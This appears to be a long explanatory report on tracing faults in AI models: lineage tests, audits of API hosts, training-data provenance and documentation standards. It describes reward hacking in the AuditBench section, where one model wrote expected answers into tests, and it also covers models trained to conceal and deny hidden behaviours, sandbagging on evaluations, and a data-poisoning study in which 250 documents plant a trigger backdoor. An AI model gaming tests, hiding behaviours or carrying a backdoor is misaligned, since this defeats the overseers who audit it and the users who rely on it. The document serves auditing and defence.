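The missing information about how Composer 2 was built already existed. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after measuring how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of state and how efficiently they would run. Cursor then trained the model further on a large collection of data, mostly code, and applied reinforcement learning. According to a Cursor executive, about a quarter of the total computing power used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi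 base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

This division matters to anyone tracing a fault. During reinforcement learning, Cursor saw the model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. The company watched for such habits and sometimes added new rewards to correct them. A customer who noticed the same kind of comments in the finished product, and knew only the name Composer, would have no reason to look at Moonshot's training. Now that Composer is known to be built on Kimi K2.5, the customer can give that model the same task with the same tools. If the comments don't appear, Cursor's training becomes the more likely cause.

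In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party treated Composer as one case of a wider problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product. The committees concluded that these copies are far harder to locate than telecoms equipment. The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash.

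Airbnb disclosed that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash disclosed that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 each. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how widely American companies use these models, and the developers have no contractual duty to help if a model develops a fault.

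DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the other models almost immediately. When a company can swap a model quickly, it can test whether the model caused a fault by trying another one, but with the embedded model that test would be a major project.

The two committee chairmen, both Republicans, want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and the report argues for that policy. But its account of the tracing problem would apply equally to an American open-weight model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's 12 recommendations, which include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Cursor's customers could have learned about Kimi from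 such a list on the first day, but not which of Composer's behaviours came from Kimi.

### Testing whether a model has changed

An outsider who can't get answers from suppliers can still test the model's output. The easiest way is to send a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and store the replies. The software firm could ask its chatbot about returns 200 times every Monday and count how many replies give a 60-day return period. This method detects only faults that the prompts cover, so a firm that never asks about warranties won't notice when those answers change.

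More general tests look for any change in the model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* requested a single token from each endpoint every hour, along with the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. A small change in those probabilities can reveal an update long before the answers look different, and one token costs very little. But the method works only where the API returns probabilities. *KBF* (2026) doesn't need them, because it uses the model's answers to fixed knowledge questions as its fingerprint. Its researchers recorded the genuine model's fingerprint through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. They had to choose one host and switch off automatic rerouting, because otherwise the reference fingerprint might have come from several different systems.

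If the API returns only text, an investigator can compare answers from the endpoint under test with answers from a trusted reference, such as the published weights run on the investigator's own computer. The two sets of answers will differ somewhat even if the models are identical, so the investigator uses a two-sample test to judge whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

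MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the reference, b and b′ are two answers from the endpoint, k is a kernel (a function that scores how similar two answers are), and E means the average over all such pairs. If both sources behave identically, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero. (Many statisticians call this quantity the squared MMD, as does *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026).)

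Suppose the firm asks both versions of its chatbot how many days a customer has to return a jacket. The reference's answers are 30, 30, 30 and 30, and the endpoint's are 30, 30, 60 and 60. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

- Within the reference, every pair matches, so the average is 1.
- Within the endpoint, 2 of the 6 pairs match, so the average is 0.33.
- Across the two, 8 of the 16 pairs match, so the average is 0.5.

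The MMD is 1 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.33. To check how often chance would produce a value this large, the firm can use a permutation test, which involves shuffling all eight answers into two new groups of four and recalculating the MMD. Of the 70 possible splits, 30 put both 60s in the same group and give an MMD just as large. A difference this large would therefore occur by chance 43% of the time, so the firm has learned almost nothing. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, that probability falls below one in ten million.

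Real answers are longer, and two answers of 50 tokens rarely match exactly. Gao and colleagues therefore used a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "You have 30 days" and "You have 60 days" match at three of four positions. With this kernel the test needs far fewer samples, but it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose the reference returns "30 days unworn" half the time and "60 days worn" the other half, while the endpoint returns "30 days worn" and "60 days unworn" equally often. Each word appears at each position equally often in both sets of answers, so the MMD is zero even though the policies are different.

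A firm can use the same calculation to track a closed model over time, with the model's answers from last month as the reference, but it must have collected those answers before anything went wrong. If it runs the test every day at a 1% significance level, it should expect three or four false alarms a year.

### How often hosted models differ from the original

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on models they had changed themselves. They compressed the models by storing the weights at lower precision, or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as the model's. With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical change about three times out of four. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

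The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in summer 2024. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with the published weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven (35%) failed. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon Bedrock on three. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so customers can afford to run their own. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that none of the companies knew about the research before it became public.

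The result dates from 2024 and covers one family of models, so it doesn't show how common such differences are today. A failed test also doesn't show that a host has secretly swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference, which could happen if it ran the right weights with a different sampling setting. The gap was still large. For one model on one task, Perplexity's version was about as far from the original Llama as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The size of the gap correlated moderately with the difference in accuracy on a programming test. After a failed test, a customer should check whether performance has got worse on the tasks they care about.

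At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that could alter answers. Together AI mentioned reduced precision, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses an earlier answer when a new question means much the same thing. Semantic caching alone could cause the refund chatbot's behaviour, since a cached answer about one shop's returns might reach another shop's customer.

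Later methods try to tell whether unexpected output comes from a different model or just different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts change the output through temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts that they don't document. These settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas if a host secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model, only those answers will look odd. The method therefore first adjusts for any shift in the whole batch and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the claimed model. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses when given the same options, rather than comparing text.

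The fewer requests a host diverts, the more an auditor has to send. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a rule for the number:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of those answers reveals the substitute, and δ is the risk of missing it. If a host diverts 10% of requests, half of the diverted answers are recognisable and the auditor accepts a 5% risk, m is about 60. If the host diverts 1%, m is about 600. But m is only the number of requests needed to receive one revealing answer. If genuine answers also look suspicious 5% of the time, those 600 requests will produce about 30 false signs and 3 real ones, so the auditor needs many more requests or a better test. The same researchers found that whether an audit can detect reduced precision depends on both the model and the questions.

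An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can use a rank-based test. *DiFR* (2025) describes a version that takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the auditor's own copy. The auditor then checks how highly the copy ranks the tokens that the endpoint chose. If the two models are the same, these ranks should be spread evenly, as chance would produce, so clustering at one end means that something is different.

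### Testing where a model came from

None of these tests could have shown that Composer came from Kimi. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 42 steps of fine-tuning were enough for the test to distinguish a model from its original more than half the time. This worked on Wikipedia text even when the model had been fine-tuned on code. After training as heavy as Cursor's, even a model derived from Kimi would fail a test for being identical to it. A lineage test has to measure whether two models are more alike than unrelated models would be.

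An investigator who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they learned from similar text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a strong match across many layers is good evidence that one model came from the other or that both came from the same parent. Someone who wants to hide the connection can reorder the units inside a layer and adjust the next layer to fit. This leaves every answer unchanged but makes a simple comparison miss the match, so a careful test matches up the units first. Extensive further training also weakens the resemblance, and a customer without access to the product's weights can't use this method.

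Alternatively, an investigator can compare the model's behaviour with that of known models. Asking a model who made it proves little, because the system prompt can supply a name, and training text from the web includes other models' descriptions of themselves. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses habits that are harder to notice. The investigator requests a single-token answer many times and records how often each answer comes back. For instance, a model asked for a random number will probably favour some numbers, and these differ between models. The investigator then matches the frequencies against those of a collection of known models. This can suggest a model's family or check a particular claim about its origin, and it needs only the model's text output.

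Similar behaviour is weaker evidence that one model descends from another than similar weights are. When Gao and colleagues measured the distance between 13 models, models from the same family usually resembled each other more than models of the same size did. But two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4, were not close, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee a resemblance. Unrelated models can also behave alike because they were trained on the same web pages.

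A model may also resemble another because its developer trained it on that model's answers. The House committees cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and reproduce their abilities. A model made this way could share the original's phrases and preferences without containing any of its weights. A behavioural test would detect a relationship in both cases, but could not show whether the developer had copied weights or answers. An investigator should at least compare the suspect model with several possible source models and with a few models that can't be related to it. If it resembles Kimi no more than it resembles the unrelated models, the resemblance is not evidence that it was derived from Kimi.

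| Test | What the investigator needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | A set of questions and stored answers from before the change | Misses anything the questions don't cover |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them, and regular earlier readings | Detects an update but not its cause |
| MMD on answers | About 250 answers each from the endpoint and a trusted reference | An honest change of settings can look like another model |
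| Rank-based test | The claimed model's weights and the computers to run them | Requires knowing the host's settings |
| Comparison of weights | Both models' weights | Reordered units or long retraining can hide a match |
| One-token answers | Text access and a collection of known models | The true parent may be missing, or training text may be shared |
| Reading network traffic | A product that sends readable requests from the user's computer | The name in the request may be false |

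### How much inside access helps

With these tests, the software firm can identify which model it is using and check whether someone has changed it. The tests are less useful for finding a tendency that nobody has yet described, such as a habit of pleasing customers that has so far appeared only in answers to questions about refunds. One might expect an investigator looking for such a habit to do better with access to the model's activations.

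For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into 56 models. The 14 behaviours included flattery, loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and praising everything that Anthropic's researchers did. The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with a different set of tools each time, and finished with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

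With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best results came from black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. One gives the model raw text without the chat format and lets it continue. Another writes the beginning of the model's reply and has the model finish it, and a third has the model write the user's next message. None of these tools helped when the agent operated them itself. When a second model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all, the success rate rose to 58.0% with raw text, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with partly written replies.

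Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than these three. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to investigate, but on others they made no difference or lowered it. One tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the altered models often produced false confessions. The agent wasted time following these up, and its overall success fell to 22.3%.

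The agent's poor use of good evidence was part of the difficulty. One model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. An internal tool correctly pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The result is therefore better evidence of what this investigator could do with internal tools than of how much information the activations contain.

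The black-box tools also required more access than most customers have. A shopper typing into a chat window can't remove the chat format or write the start of the reply. The software firm probably can, if it rents an open-weight model from a host that accepts raw text, but the developer of a closed model may not allow it. Raw text worked best, with a success rate over 80%, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which look much like the text the models were given to continue. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to investigate, and investigations uncovered the hidden behaviour of the most resistant group only 22.2% of the time on average. On that group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

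Those failures support the argument that black-box access is not enough for an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more answers from the same test won't reveal the difference. The same is true of a habit with an unusual trigger, like that of the student model that replied in French only when a prompt contained a female name. An auditor with the weights can at least look for signs of a hidden ability in the activations, or train the model briefly to see whether a missing skill returns. But *AuditBench* gives little reason to think the weights alone would be enough, since the internal tools also failed on the most resistant models.

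The access an auditor needs depends on what they are trying to establish. Hospitals needed no inside access to show that Epic's first model was inaccurate, because they had good records of what happened to their patients. Finding out why would have required the inputs, the outcome labels and the data that Epic used in development. In the refund case, a black-box audit might show that the chatbot tends to please customers, and running the open-weight base model without the firm's fine-tuning might show that the tendency was already there. Neither test, nor an examination of the model's activations, would show whether the tendency came from generous raters or generous training documents. To find that out, the firm needs the developer's training data and reward signals, or the developer's help.

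## Recording data and training runs during development

A developer can help trace a fault to a model's training data only if it kept suitable records while building the model. Much of the evidence disappears quickly, because engineers edit scripts and training overwrites the weights at every step. Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what a developer did to it. Hohensinner and colleagues include fine-tuning data and settings in this record, as well as pretraining text. A developer also needs to record each training run so that someone can later establish how the data produced a particular set of weights.

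### One web page's route into a model

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually complete account of how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of open language models. Suppose that a web page with advice on returning shoes had gone through a pipeline like theirs. A full record of this invented page might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The web address, and the crawl that collected the page |
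| Date | Fetched on 14 May 2023; date of writing unknown |
| Licence | None stated |
| Filters | Passed the checks for spam, length, repetition and English |
| Duplicates | Three identical copies and one near-copy removed, with their addresses |
| Changes | Menu and a 620-byte cookie notice cut |
| Content hash | One for the page as fetched, another for the final text |
| Mixture weight | In the top 5% of its topic for quality, so included seven times |
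| Training steps | 12,408, 57,113 and five others |

The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters cut this to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, so about 96% of the documents were removed. An investigator who wants to know why a model lacks information about some subject needs to know which documents were removed and under which rule. At 100 bytes per removed document, that record would take up about 24 terabytes. Storing only the number of documents removed for each website and rule would take much less space and would often be good enough.

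The team found exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a text that change completely if a single character changes. They used a second method, MinHash, to find near-copies by estimating how much two texts overlap. They kept only the copy with the latest crawl date from each group of near-copies. The remaining copy of the shoe advice could therefore come from a site that copied it years after someone else wrote it. If the record names only that copy and the original publisher asks whether the developer used their page, the developer will wrongly answer no.

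The pipeline also cut passages of 500 bytes or more that were repeated across the collection, keeping at least one copy of each. An edit like this changes the hash, so the record needs one hash from before the edit and one from after.

Next, the team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and decided how much of each to use. In one example, Ettinger and colleagues discard the bottom 40% of a topic and include the top 5% seven times. Nobody could tell from a page alone how many times it was used in training.

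The last field requires a record of the order in which the training run used the data. The institute's first model family, described in *OLMo* (2024), came with tools for looking up the data used at each training step. The data mixes released with Olmo 3 are reconstructions. They include every token the training run used and every document that contributed at least one, so a listed page may have contributed only a sentence.

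### Text that another model wrote

For synthetic text, the developer also has to record which model and version generated it, the prompt and settings used, and the source material. Developers use a lot of synthetic text. After pretraining, Olmo 3 was trained in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens to improve particular skills, and more than half of those tokens came from datasets labelled as synthetic.

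One of these datasets, CraneMath, consists of mathematical web pages that Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote using a prompt from an earlier dataset. If it contains a mistake, the cause could be the original page, the prompt or Qwen3. An investigator who has all three can rewrite the page with a different model and see whether the mistake appears again.

Training data can often be traced only as far as another company's model. For example, the Olmo team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to turn Reddit discussions into quiz questions, which supplied 5.9% of the tokens in one stage of training.

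### Finding every model that saw a file

A provenance graph connects each file, dataset and model to whatever the developer made from it. Suppose the firm behind the refund chatbot has built three versions. (All three start from the same base model, which this drawing leaves out.)

```
old transcripts --> set A --> chatbot 1 --> synthetic chats --+

|

v
new transcripts --+---------------------------------------> set B --> chatbot 2
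                  |
                  +--> set C --> chatbot 3
```

To find out which models the old transcripts may have influenced, the firm starts at that file and follows every arrow forwards. Chatbot 1 trained on the file. Chatbot 2 did not, but it trained on conversations written by chatbot 1 and could have picked up the 60-day promise from them. No path leads from the file to chatbot 3. The arrows need labels, such as "copied into" and "wrote", so the firm can tell direct use from indirect influence.

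If chatbots 1 and 2 promise 60 days and chatbot 3 doesn't, the old transcripts are a likely cause, but the firm would have to confirm this by retraining. The graph records the transcripts as a single file. If a customer asks the firm to delete one conversation, the firm needs a record for each conversation.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of English, lists the earlier models that each of its open models was trained from. OLMo-2-1B, for example, began as a base model and then went through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. Because each stage is available as a separate model, an investigator can put the same question to all of them and see where a behaviour first appears. The researchers downloaded each model under its default label, which can later point to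 different files, so they also recorded a hash of the exact version.

### Recording the run

The same data can produce different models, so the developer has to record the training run as well.

| What to save | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Code, including edits nobody committed, and library versions | Run the same program |
| The full configuration, including defaults | Find a setting that nobody chose deliberately |
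| Random seeds | Repeat the starting weights and the shuffling |
| Data order | See what the model read just before a habit appeared |
| Reward models, automatic graders and their prompts | Score old answers again |
| Checkpoints, with the optimiser's running averages | Date the start of a habit, or resume from that point |
| Hardware, crashes and restarts | Explain why a second run differs |
| The reason for each decision, and the rejected options | Distinguish a considered choice from an accident |

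Software can collect most of this automatically. With MLflow, a widely used experiment tracker, a few lines of code save a run's settings, its loss at each step and any files it produces. DVC, one of the tools listed in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), links versions of a dataset to versions of the code.

The reasons for design choices are harder to record because often nobody writes them down. The Olmo 3 team chose its topic proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best. But its own web data wasn't ready, so it ran these tests on an older dataset and expected the results to carry over to the new data. Someone who saw only the final proportions could not know that they depended on this assumption. If Olmo 3 turned out to be weak in some subject, the assumption would be one of the first things to check.

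### Why a rerun can still differ

Even with the same code, data and seeds, a second run can produce different weights. One reason is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

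Training adds up enormous numbers of values across many processors, in an order that can depend on timing or the number of processors. The largest Olmo 3 model trained on 512 chips for the first nine and a half days and then on 1,024, with restarts after crashes. Engineers can force a fixed order on the same hardware, but this usually slows training somewhat.

Tiny rounding differences can grow during training. At the growth rate of 0.4% per step that Lee and colleagues found in a small model, a difference would double about every 170 steps. In reinforcement learning, a single different token can also change the rest of the model's answer, so training then scores a different answer. If the grader is another company's model, that company may have changed or withdrawn it since the original run.

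The developer should therefore keep the original checkpoints rather than rely on recreating them. Reruns are still useful for testing causes if the investigator does several and checks whether the behaviour returns, rather than whether the weights match.

### What projects record in practice

Most of the evidence on practice comes from open-source projects, because anyone can inspect their code. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Khomh and Li, 2023) examined 110 of these projects and found that 86 had at least one logging statement, a line of code that reports what the program is doing. On average there was one per 290 lines of code, while earlier studies had found one per 51 lines in Java programs and one per 30 in C and C++.

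About 2,000 of these statements were sorted by stage of work. Model training accounted for 35.8%, data processing for 15.8% and data loading for 14.5%. Evaluation accounted for only 6.2% and deployment for 3.7%. Most of the rest were in code unrelated to machine learning.

A follow-up study, *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), examined what logging statements record in 85 projects that used software for privacy, fairness, explainability or security. One might expect the developers of these projects to be more careful than most. Of 340 sampled statements, 14.1% recorded training settings, 5.0% the model's performance and 4.4% its weights. Another 73.2% recorded no metric and were mostly debugging messages, which rarely help anyone reconstruct a run a year later. These percentages don't show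 how many projects lacked a proper record, since a single statement can save a whole configuration.

Developers use experiment trackers mainly during training. Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, studied 969 projects that depended on at least one of eight such tools. They found that 189 projects used MLflow for training, but only 9 used it for validation, which tests whether a model works. For Weights & Biases, the numbers were 388 and 20. Only 24 projects ran any of the eight tools in their automated GitHub workflows. One user of the tool Kedro had asked for a way to link an output to a version of the pipeline, "not just a date/time", which is a basic requirement for tracing.

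The extra work may be one reason for the patchy use. *MLXP* (2024) cites earlier research which found that having to add tracking code to their programs may discourage developers. In *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2026) suspect that projects using both ordinary logs and trackers end up with duplicated or scattered records, and they plan to test this on 444 projects.

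Large AI companies may keep much better records than these projects do. OpenAI evidently saved the answers its model gave during reinforcement learning, since it was able to compare them for mentions of goblins. Outsiders have no comparable sample of the companies' private code.

Tracing where datasets come from is a separate problem, because developers often combine collections that someone else has already combined. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 44 fine-tuning collections containing 1,858 datasets. Legal and AI experts helped trace each dataset's sources, licence and conditions, and the project published a tool that generates a provenance card for each one. The auditors also found that people increasingly released data under licences written for software. A developer that recorded only a collection's name would have to repeat much of this work to find out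 which data it was allowed to use.

### A record for every training example

Experiment trackers normally record whole runs and datasets. Chen and colleagues' system, FG-Trac, records whether each example was used for training or testing, and when it was used in training. At selected checkpoints, FG-Trac also calculates a version of the TracIn score to estimate how each example affected particular predictions.

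To make later tampering detectable, FG-Trac hashes every log entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the Merkle root, is left. It publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no participant can change unnoticed. If someone edits an entry, the root recomputed from the log no longer matches the published one. An auditor can check one entry among six million using about 23 other hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes.

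The time and storage needed for recording depend on what the system logs. On a small image classifier, FG-Trac lengthened each pass through the data by less than 2% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of records over 100 passes. On two datasets of brain scans, each pass took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long, partly because FG-Trac had to compute the influence scores. Accuracy barely changed in any of these tests, and the finished medical models took practically the same time to make a prediction.

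The classifier's records take about 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, a log of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take less than a terabyte. But the records for one of the medical datasets took more than a megabyte per person, so this estimate holds only for a log of which examples were used and when. Influence scores for a large language model would require far more resources.

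Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac can't stop an operator from bypassing the logging. FG-Trac can prove that nobody has altered an entry since the root was published, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete.

### Why 250 documents can matter

Research on data poisoning gives a reason to record every training document, even when a model learns from hundreds of millions of them. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to change the model's behaviour. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can easily miss it.

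Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got more training text, as is normal, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

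The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeable damage, and successful attacks raised it by more than 200. When the team fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

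A summary of the data by percentage therefore can't rule out a backdoor, and neither can a spot check. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so if the average document had 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million would be poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about three million for a 95% chance.

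If a user stumbles on the trigger, a developer with good records can search the training text for it, look up where the matching documents came from, and then check everything else from the same sites, including any pages with a different trigger. The provenance graph shows which other models were trained on those pages. The record of training steps shows how many poisoned documents each checkpoint had been trained on, so the developer can restart from a checkpoint saved before the first of them.

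The record should also include how often each document was repeated. If repeated copies count like separate documents, an attacker who got 36 pages into a data tier that the developer trains on seven times would have the equivalent of about 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the study does not show how many would get past a developer's filters. It also does not show that 250 pages could make a model promise 60-day returns to everyone. Clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger phrase, so little in the data contradicts the poisoned documents, whereas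 many ordinary pages mention 30-day returns.

### What a fully open release lets outsiders check

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses "fully open" for a release that includes the weights, the training data, the code and a recipe detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. The Olmo 3 release also included checkpoints from every stage and the training logs.

Outsiders can use published training data to check whether a model had already seen the questions it was tested on. Researchers often run reinforcement learning experiments on open-weight models whose pretraining data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, cite studies in which meaningless rewards seemed to work as well as correct ones. They suggest contamination as a possible explanation, meaning that the training data included the test questions. Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers can search it for those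 questions. The team also removed overlaps between its reinforcement learning data and the earlier training text so that others could study the effect of the rewards separately.

Outsiders can also restart training from the middle. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, an older family of fully open models. They loaded a model with 6.9 billion weights from halfway through its training and continued with poisoned data added. They could do this because the release included the code and the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Restarting midway let them test many mixtures without doing a full run each time. A full run of the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, at a cost the team puts at $2.75 million, so few outsiders will repeat it.

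### Storage, privacy and legal exposure

Checkpoints take up most of the storage. To resume training properly with AdamW, a developer needs the weights and two running averages for each weight. At 4 bytes per number, that is 384 gigabytes per checkpoint for a model with 32 billion weights. The first OLMo release included more than 500 checkpoints for each model, saved every 1,000 steps. For a 32-billion-weight model, 500 checkpoints would take up 192 terabytes. By comparison, the Olmo 3 web text is 36.5 terabytes. A developer can save money by keeping fewer checkpoints, but it will then know less precisely when the model picked up a habit.

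Privacy is harder to protect because a record that can be used to find one person's data is itself sensitive. FG-Trac replaces each person's identifier with a hash, but anyone with a list of patient numbers could hash them all and look for matches. Publishing the training text creates a larger risk. The Olmo team used language models to look for personal information in its collection of PDFs and removed 4.9% of the documents at that stage. The check for sensitive details covered only the first page of each document, so it could have missed a bank account number on page three.

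Records help when someone asks a developer to delete their data. Hohensinner and colleagues found no general method for erasing data from a trained model, but with records the developer can at least identify which models were trained on that data and leave it out of the next one.

Precise records also create legal exposure, because a copyright owner who wants to sue can use a list of sources as evidence. This gives developers a reason to keep vague records, or none. Developers who respect licences may also have to give up good data. The Olmo team found several strong datasets whose licences were too restrictive, so it had an openly available model write replacements. The mathematical replacements did slightly better than the originals in short trials. The replacement for a programming dataset at first raised a test score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, but raised it by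 13.5 points when the team used more of the replacement data.

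## Documents handed to those who build on a model

Few developers publish their records as the Olmo team does. A firm that builds on someone else's model usually has to rely on documents the developer prepared for outsiders, which contain only a small part of what the developer knows.

| Document | Who fills it in | Main fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The people who made the dataset | Purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, suitable uses, upkeep | What is in this data, and how did it get there? |
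| Model card | The model's developer | Intended uses, training, test results, limits, ethical risks | What is this model for, and how well does it work? |
| System card | The provider of the finished system | Safeguards, tests before release, risks found | How does the whole system behave? |
| Bill of materials | The developer, or its build software | Names, versions, hashes, licences, datasets, parent models | What is this product made of? |
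| Version notice or change log | Whoever releases or runs the software | Date, version, what changed | What changed, and when? |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet listing their characteristics. For the refund chatbot, a datasheet giving the dates of the customer-service transcripts could have pointed to the outdated 60-day policy within minutes. Researchers at Google proposed model cards a year later. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) names food nutrition labels as another inspiration. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, displays a model's card on the model's page.

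Meta and OpenAI began publishing system cards in 2022. A system card covers the model and the safeguards around it, such as filters, so it can describe behaviour that the weights alone would not produce. System cards have no common template, which makes it hard to compare them or notice what one leaves out.

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of a product's parts. Software companies use such lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP. Companies tend to choose SPDX for tracking licences and origins and CycloneDX for tracking security flaws. Both now have fields for AI. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few developers have adopted them, partly for lack of easy-to-use tools, and that the two formats are sometimes incompatible.

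*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a volunteer group wrote SPDX's AI fields between 2021 and 2024. The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 20 for models and 18 for datasets. The AI profile covers a model's identity, architecture, training and risks, while the Dataset profile covers origin, collection, preprocessing and known biases. Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are required, because the group wanted a list that real projects could complete. A bill of materials can therefore be valid and still omit most of what an investigator needs.

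Version notices and change logs are the simplest of these documents, and often the most useful when a fault appears suddenly. However, they list only changes that the developer noticed and thought worth announcing. Anthropic's load-balancing change of 29 August 2025, for example, looked routine even to the company's engineers. Model cards can also change after a firm has read them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that a firm record the exact version of the model it chose and the provider documents it relied on. If it also saves a copy of the card, it can later check whether the developer had disclosed a limitation at the time.

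### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory. Paragraph 1(b) of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, input limits and software versions, and the type and origin of its training data.

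A voluntary code gives providers a standard way to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks each field as meant for downstream developers, national authorities or the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Downstream developers should get their part without asking, while the authorities see theirs only when the AI Office requests it.

| Subject | What downstream developers get | What only the authorities can request |
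|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, release dates, parent models | Evidence of authenticity, such as a file hash |
| Design | About 20 words on the architecture | Key design choices and the reasons for them |
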